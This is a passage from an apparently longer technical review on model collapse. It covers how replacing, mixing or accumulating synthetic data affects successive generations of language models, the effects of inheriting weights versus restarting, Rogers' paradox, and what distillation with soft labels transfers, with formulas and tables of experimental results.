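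A repeat of the experiment used Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, as the judge, and compositionality ended at 0.47. The result therefore probably did not depend on having a judge from the LLaMA family, but Flan-T5-XL had also learned from human text.

A better test would use LLaMA-2-13B to keep the 70 percent of passages to which it assigns the highest probability, regardless of whether they communicate anything. If compositionality were preserved just as well, outside information would be enough to explain the effect. Another version could use the lineage's own base model as the judge, which would keep the communicative pressure without adding knowledge beyond what each generation starts with.

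## How much fresh data does a chain need?

Most of the lineages described so far trained each model only on the previous model's output. Researchers call this replacement, because each generation's text replaces everything before it. Developers can instead mix fresh human text with the previous model's output in every training set. Or they can accumulate data, keeping all earlier text, including the original human text, and adding each new model's output. How much fresh data a lineage needs depends on which of these methods its developers choose and on what they count as failure.

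### Why keeping old data limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on very simple children's stories, and started every generation from random weights. Under replacement, the models became worse at predicting the original stories with each generation. Under accumulation, they stayed as good or improved slightly. The accumulated training sets were also larger, so the researchers ran a control in which each model trained on an equally large set written by its predecessor. These models still got worse over the generations, but more slowly.

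A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose each generation estimates an average, then draws a batch of new numbers centred on its estimate. Let $e_i$ be the sampling error in batch $i$, and $v$ the variance of each such error. Under replacement, every new estimate equals the old one plus a new error, so after $n$ generations the expected squared error is $nv$. Under accumulation, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the pool:

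$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{i-1}{i}\,\hat\mu_{i-1}+\frac{1}{i}\,(\hat\mu_{i-1}+e_i)=\hat\mu_{i-1}+\frac{e_i}{i}$$

Squaring turns each $1/i$ into $1/i^2$, and the sum of these terms has a limit:

$$v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v\approx1.64\,v$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for a chain of linear regression models, each of which labels data for the next. They also consider chains that discard old data but produce more in each generation, as in their control experiment. For these chains, the terms are $1/i$, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

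| Generations | Replacement | Larger batches, old data discarded | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The numbers in the table are multiples of the first generation's error. Accumulation keeps the error from growing much but doesn't reduce it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learner who used only the original batch would stay at 1. The model-written numbers contain no new information about the true average, so they only add noise.

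Models can also lose rare features while their average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, accumulating data preserved broad differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

### When accumulation fails

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the analysis to maximum-likelihood training, the usual method for language models, which looks for the weights that make the training data most probable. Their chains start with $n$ real examples, and each model adds $n$ of its own, so after 100 rounds only about 1 percent of the pool is real. They prove that the final model's error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of generations, as long as $n$ is larger than a certain power of the logarithm of the number of generations.

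The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and that any output possible under one setting of the weights is possible under all of them. It also assumes that the probability of each output changes smoothly as the weights change, and that the data carry some information about every weight.

Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost immediately. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's examples, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model learns this almost perfectly but leaves a tiny probability, proportional to $1/n$, for numbers between 2 and 3. However large $n$ is, there is a real chance that the model's $n$ outputs include at least one such stray number. The model family includes distributions with an extremely narrow spike, which can give a single number an enormous probability density. The second model therefore puts a spike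 on the stray number, which outweighs all the original data still in the training set. In this family, a distribution with a very narrow spike must also be noticeably distorted elsewhere, so the second model ends up far from the true distribution.

The example is artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a smooth model could fail this way. They believe that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. Language models meet one of the conditions because they give every token some probability, but two others fit them less well. No model represents human text exactly, and in a large network many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, so the data can't determine every weight.

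Accumulating data may also fail to protect steps that come before model fitting. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study one such step, in which statisticians choose a few relevant variables from thousands, such as gene measurements. If models supply the labels, they can change which variables look relevant. Keeping old data prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. If the pooled ranking is wrong on average, a larger sample makes the wrong choice more certain.

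### A formula for mixing

Le describes mixing with a formula for the share of knowledge that a lineage holds. The units can be words or facts, and $q_t$ is the share of them that generation $t$ has:

$$q_{t+1}=\phi+(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t$$

Fresh supply, $\phi$, is the chance that the fresh part of the next training set contains a given unit. Copying fidelity, $\sigma$, is the chance that the model-written part passes the unit on if the previous generation had it. The rate of change, $u$, is the chance that a fact stops being true between generations, and it is zero if facts never change.

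With $\phi=0.3$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $u=0$, a lineage that starts with everything holds $0.3+0.7\times0.8\times1=0.86$ of it after one generation and $0.3+0.56\times0.86$, or about 0.78, after two. The share levels off where $q=0.3+0.56q$, at $0.3/0.44$, or about 0.68. A lineage that starts with nothing climbs to the same level.

Fresh data alone would provide only 0.30, and copying alone would lose a fifth of what remained in every generation. Together they maintain more than twice as much as fresh data alone. Better copying can partly make up for a shortage of fresh data. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.95 would make the lineage settle at 0.90, slightly higher than doubling $\phi$ to 0.6 would.

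### What 10 percent fresh text preserves

Le tested mixing on the trigram lineages that lost four-fifths of their rare words when they trained only on their own output. Each training set stayed the same size, but part of it now came from new random selections of the book's sentences. These are the results for Darwin after 12 generations:

| Fresh text | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Rare words in the whole training set | Neutral drift predicts | Rise in perplexity on human text |
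|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.7-fold |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.8-fold |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.3-fold |

The word counts are relative to the first generation's training text. The share of rare words in the whole training set for Melville was within 0.02 of the share for Darwin in every row, but perplexity rose less for Melville than for Darwin.

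The first 10 percent of fresh text helped most, raising the share of rare words by 0.29. Going from 30 to 50 percent raised it by only 0.11. One reason is that a small sample contains more than its proportional share of the vocabulary. A word expected to occur once in a full training set has a 63 percent chance of appearing in it and a 9.5 percent chance of appearing in a tenth of it. The smaller sample is therefore about 15 percent as likely as the full set to include the word, which matches the figure Le measured.

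Copying also keeps words from many earlier batches of fresh text in the training set. With 10 percent fresh text, each fresh occurrence of a word leaves an average of 0.9 copies in the next generation's text, 0.81 in the one after that, and so on.

Neutral drift predicts these levels because a trigram model passes on single words almost as if it were drawing them at random from its training text. To add fresh data to the baseline, Le drew part of each training set from the previous generation's word counts and the rest from real sentences. Biologists model migration into a small population the same way, with newcomers bringing back variants that had died out. The baseline was off by at most 0.028 in every generation of every mixed lineage. The formula with $\phi$ and $\sigma$ is less exact for words because it uses a single $\sigma$ for all of them, even though a word with many copies is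 harder to lose than a word with one.

Lineages of the pre-trained model OPT-125m also levelled off. With 10, 30 and 50 percent fresh text, they kept 0.69, 0.81 and 0.89 of their rare words, compared with 0.59 without any. Perplexity rose from 47 to 68, 56 and 52, compared with 102 without fresh text. The first 10 percent of fresh text lowered final perplexity more than the next 20 percentage points did, but it did not preserve more rare words.

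When Le's trigram lineages accumulated data instead, they necessarily kept every rare word, because the original text stayed in the training set. Their perplexity on human text still rose 1.3-fold for Darwin and 1.4-fold for Melville, so the models had become slightly worse at predicting it.

Fresh data also make old errors fade. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that if a share $f$ of each training set is fresh and each generation's errors are small, the contribution of an error made $m$ generations ago is multiplied by $(1-f)^{2m}$. After ten generations, 12 percent of that contribution remains with 10 percent fresh data, and about a millionth with 50 percent. If every generation makes new errors of the same size, the total levels off at about 5.3 times one generation's contribution with 10 percent fresh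 data, and at 1.3 times with 50 percent.

### Can 1 percent of synthetic data be too much?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that even 1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their main analysis concerns linear regression with $n$ examples and $d$ input variables. Most of the labels follow the true rule, but a share $p$ follow a different rule. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the error is approximately

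$$\frac{\tau^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

where $\tau^2$ is the amount of random noise in the labels and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. The trained model learns a blend of the two rules, so its answers are off by $p$ times that difference. More data reduce the first term but not the second.

However, the second term can be small. If $\tau^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, then 1 percent of synthetic data adds an error of only 0.0001, which exceeds the first term only when there are more than 10,000 examples per input variable. At 10 percent, the threshold is 100 examples per variable, which is much more worrying.

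In experiments with small image networks, improvement leveled off as the training sets grew. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of original and synthetic stories, the synthetic stories slowed improvement. They expect improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not run far enough to show this.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their lineages estimate the centre and spread of a bell curve. They accumulate data, and every new batch contains some real samples, which the learner can't tell apart from the synthetic ones. Let $f_t$ be the fresh share of batch $t$, $b_t$ its size, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool once it has been added. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

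$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} f_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty$$

Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of that round's new real samples. With batches of equal size, batch $t$ makes up about $1/t$ of the pool. A constant share of fresh data in each batch is then enough, even 1 percent, because $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without bound. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls very slowly, as $1/\ln t$ does, but $1/\sqrt t$ falls too fast. After 20,000 generations, $1/\ln t$ is still about 10 percent, so being able to lower the share over time has little practical importance.

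The speed of convergence matters more. If at least half of each batch is real, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. Below half, the squared error falls only in proportion to $N^{-2f}$, where $N$ is the amount of data and $f$ is the fraction that is real. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 10 percent is real, and about $10^{15}$ times as much when 1 percent is. In one calculation, a pool of a million samples, 100,000 of them real, gave an estimate as accurate as roughly 100 real samples would have given. Amin and colleagues found the same threshold at one half.

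### Which assumptions separate the results?

The most important difference between the two analyses is the source of the synthetic data. In Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis, the data come from a fixed source with the same error every time. In Turgeman and Tirer's, they come from the latest model in the chain, so they improve as the model does. Turgeman and Tirer's estimate of the centre is also correct on average, so its errors are random and can cancel out. Real training data probably include both kinds of error, because web text contains the output of many old models, whose errors are fixed, while a new model may make smaller errors than its predecessor.

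The papers also define collapse differently. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, study distributions over discrete outcomes, such as words. They show that if the chance of drawing a real sample falls to zero, however slowly, learning becomes less efficient than with real data alone. They count this loss of efficiency as collapse because they define collapse by how performance improves with more data. Turgeman and Tirer would not count it as long as the estimates eventually reach the truth. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies at least eight published definitions, some of which conflict.

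A steady supply of fresh data isn't always enough, even when a chain trains only on that data and its own output. Amin and colleagues consider learners that must find the point on a line where the correct label changes from 0 to 1. If models supply more than half of the new labels, learners trained in the ordinary way can stop improving before they find that point. This makes sense because the models' wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones. When the task is to estimate an average, by contrast, every real sample moves the estimate slightly towards the true value. Amin and colleagues prove that other learning methods can succeed with any amount of synthetic data, provided that computation is unlimited.

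Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on small photographs. Whenever some of the new pictures were real, every later model did better than the first. But when a large share was synthetic, the models eventually stopped improving, which their theory doesn't predict. They suggest that better training or a larger model might help. A persistent error of the kind Dohmatob and colleagues describe would also stop the improvement.

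The half-synthetic threshold is probably more useful to a developer than either headline. If 24 percent of web pages contain model-written text and that share grows by eight percentage points a year, it will pass half around the end of 2029. The comparison is rough, because these pages also contain human writing and developers don't train on a random sample of the web.

### Who will write the fresh data?

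All these results take the supply of fresh data as given. But people write that data, and they may write less of it if they can ask a model instead of finding things out. Le modelled this as a choice. People can learn a fact for themselves at a cost $c$ and always be right, or ask the model for free and be right with probability $a$, the model's accuracy. A correct answer is worth 1, so learning has an expected payoff of $1-c$ and asking has one of $a$. The next model is trained on what people then write, together with a share $s$ that the current model writes directly.

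While the model is more accurate than $1-c$, asking pays better and more people switch to it. They repeat what the model told them, so the fresh share of the training data falls and the next model is less accurate. If accuracy drops below $1-c$, people go back to learning. The two balance at

$$a^*=1-c$$

If finding something out costs 0.3, the model ends up right 70 percent of the time. In a world that doesn't change, the fresh share of the training data at this point is

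$$f^*=\frac{(1-c)(1-\sigma)}{1-(1-c)\,\sigma}$$

With $c=0.3$, copying fidelity $\sigma=0.8$ and training data written entirely by people, 32 percent of people learn for themselves. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.95 reduces this share to 10 percent but leaves accuracy at 70 percent, because people respond to the better model by learning less. More model-written text doesn't change the accuracy either, but it increases the share of people who have to learn for themselves. With $\sigma=0.8$, that share rises to 45 percent if the model writes 30 percent of the training data. If the model writes more than 68 percent, asking it is no longer worthwhile.

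At this equilibrium, people are no better off than they were without the model. This resembles Rogers' paradox in anthropology, in which copying spreads through a population without making it better off. The equilibrium result depends on everyone having the same learning cost. In one of Le's simulations, in which costs ranged from 0 to 0.6 and facts changed slowly, the average payoff was 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and people with the highest costs gained the most. Low-cost ways to check the model's answers also helped. With a learning cost of 0.3 and a checking cost of 0.05, the average payoff rose to 0.93.

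Le derived these results mathematically and simulated the same model, but has not tested them on real users or trained language models. The model assumes that people write only what they have just learned or been told, and that developers train on whatever people write. Developers who paid people to find things out could keep the fresh share above the level in the formula.

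## What changes when models inherit weights, or when the facts themselves change?

The theorem that a chain of samplers converges to the prior assumes that every learner has the same prior. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $D_t$ the text that generation $t$ trains on, at least part of which generation $t-1$ wrote. The two kinds of lineage are then

$$\text{restart: }\;\theta_t=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_0,D_t)\qquad\qquad\text{inherit: }\;\theta_t=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1},D_t)$$

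A restart lineage fits the theorem's assumption of a shared prior because every generation starts from $\theta_0$. An inherit lineage breaks it because the starting weights carry traces of every earlier training set. The prior therefore changes with each generation, and we can't use the theorem to predict where the lineage ends up. Navarro, Perfors and Kary (2017), in *When extremists win*, studied chains whose learners have different priors, but in an inherit lineage the chain itself produces the differences.

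Researchers use both designs. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes every model from the same base, even though the training data accumulate. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares lineages of both kinds and points out that when weights carry over, old synthetic text still influences later models after researchers have discarded it.

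### Passing on examples or passing on beliefs

Research on people offers a way to think about the difference. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) used Bayesian analysis and experiments with people to study when knowledge builds up along a chain whose learners also get data from the outside world. According to a summary by Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014) in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, the chain did no better than a single learner with outside data alone when each learner received outside data plus examples from the previous learner, but it eventually found the right answer when each learner received the previous learner's full beliefs, meaning the probability of every hypothesis.

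The first result is easiest to derive if every learner gets the same outside data $d$. A learner who has seen $d$ is in the position of a learner whose prior is $P(h\mid d)$, and a chain of samplers converges to its prior. If the previous learner's hypothesis follows $P(h\mid d)$ and that learner's examples are $d'$, then

$$\sum_{d'}P(h\mid d,d')\,P(d'\mid d)=P(h\mid d)$$

So the examples add nothing in the long run. With full beliefs, each learner's posterior becomes the next learner's prior, and the evidence multiplies:

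$$P_n(h)\;\propto\;P_0(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(d_i\mid h)$$

The $n$th learner knows as much as someone who had seen all the outside data that the chain ever received.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible, and each learner makes one observation that points to the right one 60 percent of the time. A sampler working alone picks the right hypothesis 52 percent of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). If learners also pass on made-up observations of the same kind, generated from whichever hypothesis they adopted, the figure stays at 52 percent. If they pass on their full beliefs, the figure rises to 65 percent after ten learners and 97 percent after a hundred.

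Copied text can still be useful. It helped Le's trigram lineages keep rare words from earlier batches of fresh text, probably because one occurrence in fresh text is enough to show that a word exists. Beppu and Griffiths' result applies more naturally to ambiguous evidence, where a learner with the wrong hypothesis produces examples as convincing as correct ones.

Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, argues that knowledge can accumulate without people communicating beliefs, because otherwise nothing could explain how people acquired the ability to communicate them. Bryson accepts that communicating beliefs speeds up accumulation.

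A large population can also accumulate information when its members pass on only their decisions, not probabilities. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) considers learners who each look at the decision of a random member of the previous generation. The better the decision fits their own evidence, the more likely they are to adopt it. Otherwise they pick someone else. In an infinite population, the share of people who hold a belief then equals its posterior probability given all the evidence anyone has seen. In one experiment, 600 people classified imaginary gemstones in three networks, each with ten generations of 20 people. Information did accumulate, although some participants made little use of what others had decided.

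Whalen and colleagues tested what happens when people pass on more than examples but less than their full beliefs. They showed each of 927 people eight blocks, four of which were "blickets". Each person saw a machine test two, four or six of the blocks, sometimes wrongly, and also saw which blocks the previous person had labelled as blickets. These labels gave a complete answer but didn't show how sure the previous person was.

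When people saw two tested blocks, their chains made fewer errors after the first generation but soon stopped improving, even though they ran for 30 generations. When people saw four, their chains improved for longer in some conditions before reaching a plateau. With six, people did well enough on their own that the testimony hardly helped. In the hardest condition, where the category depended on all three features of the blocks and people saw only two tests, their guesses about untested blocks were no better than chance. The researchers' model of full belief-passing predicted that chains would always learn the category eventually. Passing on a single best answer seems to let knowledge accumulate only up to a point.

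### Rogers' paradox

In all these chains, the facts being learned stay the same. If the facts change, even a perfect copy can become false. The anthropologist Alan Rogers analysed this problem in 1988, and Le's model of people who can ask a language model builds on that analysis. In Rogers' model, the best way to behave changes with probability $u$ in each generation. Some people find out for themselves what currently works, but incur a penalty $c$ for doing so. Others copy a random member of the previous generation without a penalty, and are right only if that person was right and the best way to behave hasn't changed since.

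Suppose being right is worth 1, with $c=0.3$ and $u=0.1$. People who find out for themselves earn 0.7. The first few copiers almost always copy someone who found out, so they are right about 90 percent of the time and earn 0.9. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. When only 26 percent of people still find out for themselves, copiers are right 70 percent of the time, and copying stops spreading. Everyone now earns 0.7, the same as before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

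How a model handles conflicting statements affects how much fresh data it needs. In one of Le's simulations, 5 percent of facts change per generation and $c$ is again 0.3. If a model's accuracy equals the share of its training text that is correct, 12 percent of that text has to be fresh at the point where copying stops spreading. If the model gives whatever answer most of the text supports, 32 percent has to be fresh, because most of the text has to support a new fact before the model will state it.

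### A world of 2,000 facts

To test whether copied knowledge goes out of date in trained models, Le invented 2,000 people with made-up names and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text was sentences such as "X lives in Y", in 16 wordings. A few people came up very often, while the 1,000 least-mentioned came up about once each. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability $u$. The fresh part of the next training set gave the current cities, and the previous model wrote the rest.

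Le ran OPT-125m lineages of both kinds for ten generations, then checked which city each model considered most probable for each person. An answer counted as outdated if the person had lived in that city before but no longer did. With 30 percent fresh text, the averages over generations 6 to 10 were:

| Facts that change per generation | Restart: correct | Restart: outdated | Inherit: correct | Inherit: outdated | Entirely fresh text: correct |
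|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

When the facts stayed the same, the inherit lineages got more than three times as many facts right as the restart lineages. They also beat models trained only on fresh text, because each generation added to what was already stored in the weights. But this second comparison favors the inherit lineages. The fresh-text lineages apparently restarted every generation, since their accuracy did not build up, and an inherit lineage trained only on fresh text would presumably have done better still.

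Much of this advantage disappeared when the facts changed. Once 10 percent of facts changed per generation, inheriting weights with 30 percent fresh text was slightly worse than restarting with entirely fresh text. With 50 percent fresh text, inheriting fell behind somewhere between 20 and 40 percent change per generation. But at every rate of change Le tried, lineages that inherited weights still gave more correct answers than lineages that restarted with the same amount of fresh text.

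The inherit lineages also gave more outdated answers than the restart lineages, and the gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because the table also counts guesses that match an old city by chance. At the fastest rate of change, a person would have had about three previous cities by the eighth generation, so a random guess among 50 cities would name one of them about 6 percent of the time. This is enough to explain why models trained only on fresh text, which did not include people's previous cities, still gave outdated answers for up to 3 percent of people. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over the cities, guessing accounts for about five of the restart lineages' 8 percentage points, but only three or four of the inherit lineages' 21.

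Le's mixing formula gives the share $q_t$ of facts that a lineage gets right. A second formula gives the share $z_t$ for which it holds an outdated answer:

$$z_{t+1}=(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(u\,q_t+z_t)$$

Outdated answers include those whose facts have just changed ($u\,q_t$) and those that were already outdated. Both persist if fresh text doesn't correct them and copying preserves them. Adding the two formulas cancels $u$, so the total share of facts for which the lineage has an answer, right or outdated, doesn't depend on how fast facts change. With a fresh supply $\phi$ of 0.3 and a copying fidelity $\sigma$ of 0.8, that total is 68 percent. If 10 percent of facts change per generation, the lineage has right answers for 60 percent of facts and outdated answers for 8 percent. If 40 percent change, the shares are 45 and 23 percent.

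To test the formulas on restart lineages, Le estimated $\phi$ and $\sigma$ in the static world and used them to predict results in the changing worlds. The predictions were off by 0.009 to 0.025 on average for people with few or moderately many mentions. The method failed for the most-mentioned people because the static lineages hardly forgot their cities, which left too little change to estimate $\phi$ and $\sigma$ separately. In the table, the restart lineages' correct and outdated answers do add up to about 0.2 in every row, although guesses inflate the sum in the last row.

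The formulas also poorly describe lineages in which models inherit weights. In these lineages, the combined share of correct and outdated answers fell from 0.65 to 0.49 as the facts changed faster. Le attributes this to fresh text overwriting old answers in the weights, a process that formulas about copying text don't cover.

Le calls these results Rogers' paradox at the level of the model. That goes too far, since nobody in the experiment chooses between copying and finding out for themselves. The results show that copied knowledge goes out of date, which causes the paradox, but the experiment doesn't address whether people would end up no better off as a result.

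### Inheriting weights can also make the loss worse

Changing text differs from changing facts because models may lack the new words, but nothing they have copied becomes false. Le trained trigram lineages on a window of 3,000 sentences that moved through the books of Darwin and Melville. With 30 percent fresh text and a stationary window, the lineages covered 81 percent of the rare words that an entirely fresh training set would have contained. Coverage was 70 percent when the window moved on completely in every generation. Neutral drift predicted these figures to within 0.009.

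Le then used 20,700 abstracts of language-processing papers posted on arXiv between January 2023 and October 2026, all written after OPT-125m's pre-training. Each generation trained on text that was 30 percent fresh. Le measured the shortfall, in nats (natural-logarithm units), in the probability these models gave to the rare words in human-written abstracts, compared with models trained on entirely fresh text.

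This time, inheriting weights made models worse at predicting rare words. In late generations, the shortfall for rare words was 0.48 nats in restart lineages and 0.83 in inherit lineages. So on average, restart models gave a rare word about 62 percent of the probability that models trained on fresh text gave it, and inherit models gave it about 44 percent. The restart lineages had levelled off, while the inherit lineages were still getting worse by 0.07 nats per generation. Moving to newer abstracts in every generation made little difference to either kind of lineage.

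*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast over 50 generations. The researchers also used OPT-125m, but trained it only on its own continuations of 1,000 passages of technical documentation. After each generation, the model answered a fixed set of prompts. A separate program turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated the logarithm of the volume these lists span. The volume shrinks as the answers become more alike.

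The logarithm fell by 151 in the restart lineage and by 1,537 in the inherit lineage. Averaged over 384 dimensions, the variance in a typical direction fell to about 67 percent of its original value in the restart lineage and 2 percent in the inherit lineage. The two lineages were similar for the first six generations. After that, the variance fluctuated with little further decline in the restart lineage but kept falling in the inherit lineage.

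The size of the difference is uncertain because Gu and colleagues report only one run of each design, and the inherit lineage's results swung widely, from −1,323 in generation 34 to −305 in the next and back to −1,285. The text differed less between the lineages than the volumes did. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the restart lineage and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the inherit lineage. But a measure of the text's reliance on a few repeated phrases ended about seven times higher in the inherit lineage.

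### Why the results point in opposite directions

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because restarting restores whatever the base model learned in pre-training. OPT-125m's pre-training data didn't include the invented people in the world of 2,000 facts, so each restart erased everything about them except what the latest training text contained. But the base model had learned a great deal of English, including many of the rare words in the abstracts and the documentation, and each restart restored that knowledge. Without restarts, fine-tuning on a narrow collection of text gradually overwrote it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This also supports the explanation that pre-trained weights helped the earlier OPT-125m lineages keep more rare words than neutral drift predicts.

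A second reason may be that errors in the weights add up. If a model's text is an unsharpened sample of its own probabilities, training on that text pushes the weights in no particular direction on average, but any finite sample still pushes them somewhere at random. A restart erases these errors, except those that affected the text, while a lineage that inherits weights accumulates them. Gu and colleagues describe another process in their lineage, which used nucleus sampling with a 95 percent threshold. As the model grew more confident, this threshold removed more and more alternatives.

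Differences in measurement may also explain part of the conflict. Le scored the facts by each model's most probable answer, but scored rare words by the probability the model gave them. An overconfident model could keep its most probable answers and still give rare words too little probability. We also don't know whether the inherit lineages that learned so many facts lost rare English words. It would help to measure facts and rare words in the same lineage, and to add facts that the base model already knew. If the main explanation is right, inheriting weights should preserve the new facts better and the old ones worse.

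### Are inherited weights like inherited beliefs?

A restart lineage may correspond to Beppu and Griffiths' learners who pass on examples, and an inherit lineage to those who pass on full beliefs. This is only an inference, because none of the experiments on language models tested the comparison. The results from the static fact world fit it well. Weights carry associations missing from the latest sample of text, and the inherit lineages learned more than they could have from any single training set, as a chain that pools its evidence would.

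But a full set of beliefs also reflects how much evidence supports each one. A Bayesian learner that had seen a thousand observations would barely change its beliefs after ten more. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't account for how much evidence came before, so a small, narrow training set can overwrite what a model learned from a vast one. The lineages trained on abstracts kept getting worse, whereas a chain that passed on full beliefs and received fresh data would have improved.

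The new data also differ, because Beppu and Griffiths' learners updated their inherited beliefs on evidence from the world, while 70 percent of the text in these inherit lineages came from the previous model. A learner that already has its predecessor's beliefs should ignore the predecessor's examples, because they contain no new information. Training software doesn't distinguish these examples from real ones, and a learner that counts both equally would be as confident after ten real observations and ten made-up ones as after twenty real ones.

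Passing on full beliefs wouldn't prevent outdated answers either, unless those beliefs included the possibility that facts change. Suppose a hundred reports say that someone lives in one city, and the person then moves. A learner that assumes people never move needs about a hundred equally reliable new reports before it considers the new city more likely. Le compares inherited weights to an individual's memory rather than to teaching. This may be the better analogy, because an inherit lineage resembles a single learner that keeps studying for ten generations, mostly from its own outputs.

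## What does one step of distillation carry over?

Most of the language model lineages described so far passed on sampled text, and some also passed on weights. Distillation can pass on the teacher's probabilities as well. These contain far more information than sampled text, but the student doesn't necessarily learn more from them.

### Samples and soft labels

A token sampled from a vocabulary of 250,624 entries, as in the larger K2-Horizon models, carries at most 17.9 bits of information. It usually carries much less, because most tokens are fairly predictable. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, one sample carries about half a bit on average. The soft labels for the same position consist of 250,624 numbers, or about four million bits at 16 bits per number. Much of this is redundant, because the model computes all these numbers from a few thousand internal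 values, but those values can still hold tens of thousands of bits.

A student trained on samples learns the teacher's probabilities very slowly. To estimate a probability of 1 percent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, it would need about 9,900 samples from the same context, but most long contexts occur only once in ordinary text.

Hinton and colleagues' student recognised a digit it had never seen, but it could rely on similarities between digits. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) removed such similarities to test whether soft labels also carry memorised information that follows no pattern. They trained a GPT-2 model to memorise 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 classes, and then trained other GPT-2 models on its soft labels for some of the sequences. Students that saw 20, 50 and 80 percent of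 the sequences gave the right class for 21, 52 and 65 percent of the sequences they had not seen, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has 1,600 weights and computes a score by multiplying each weight by one input number and adding up the results. It answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. Such a teacher can memorise up to about 3,200 random yes-or-no answers. A student that sees only some of these answers learns nothing about the rest. But if it sees the scores, each one gives it an equation for the teacher's weights, and 1,600 independent equations determine all the weights. In one experiment, the teacher had memorised about 2,000 answers, and a student that saw the scores for 80 percent of them got at least 99 percent of the others right.

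When Behrens and Zdeborová set the teacher's smallest probabilities to zero in experiments with small networks, the students recalled less. They suspect that the common shortcut of keeping only the teacher's highest probabilities would also lose what the students had recalled.

Soft labels can also pass on a teacher's failure to find a rule. In another experiment, small transformers had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Some teachers had memorised their training examples without finding the rule. Students trained on their soft labels at a temperature of 10 could recover sums that the teacher had memorised but the students had never seen. However, they also failed to find the rule, even after five times as much training. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as plain answers, students with enough examples eventually found it. This resembles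 the human experiments, in which structure emerged when learners had to work out part of the language for themselves.

In a more realistic setting, far fewer memories carried over. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 12 billion weights on a million web passages. They then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights on the teacher's soft labels for the same passages, and a baseline model of the student's size on the passages alone. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33 percent of the passages, the baseline 0.17 percent and the student 0.07 percent. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student inherited only 18. A student trained instead on text that the teacher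 had written inherited 2.7 times as many.

The two studies measured different things. Behrens and Zdeborová's students were as large as their teachers and needed to get only one answer right. A student with a 95 percent chance of ranking the right token first at each position would reproduce 50 tokens in a row only 8 percent of the time, so Borkar and colleagues' measure could miss much partial transfer. Written text also gives only one continuation, while soft labels include the probabilities of alternatives, which may be why students trained on written text reproduced more passages exactly.

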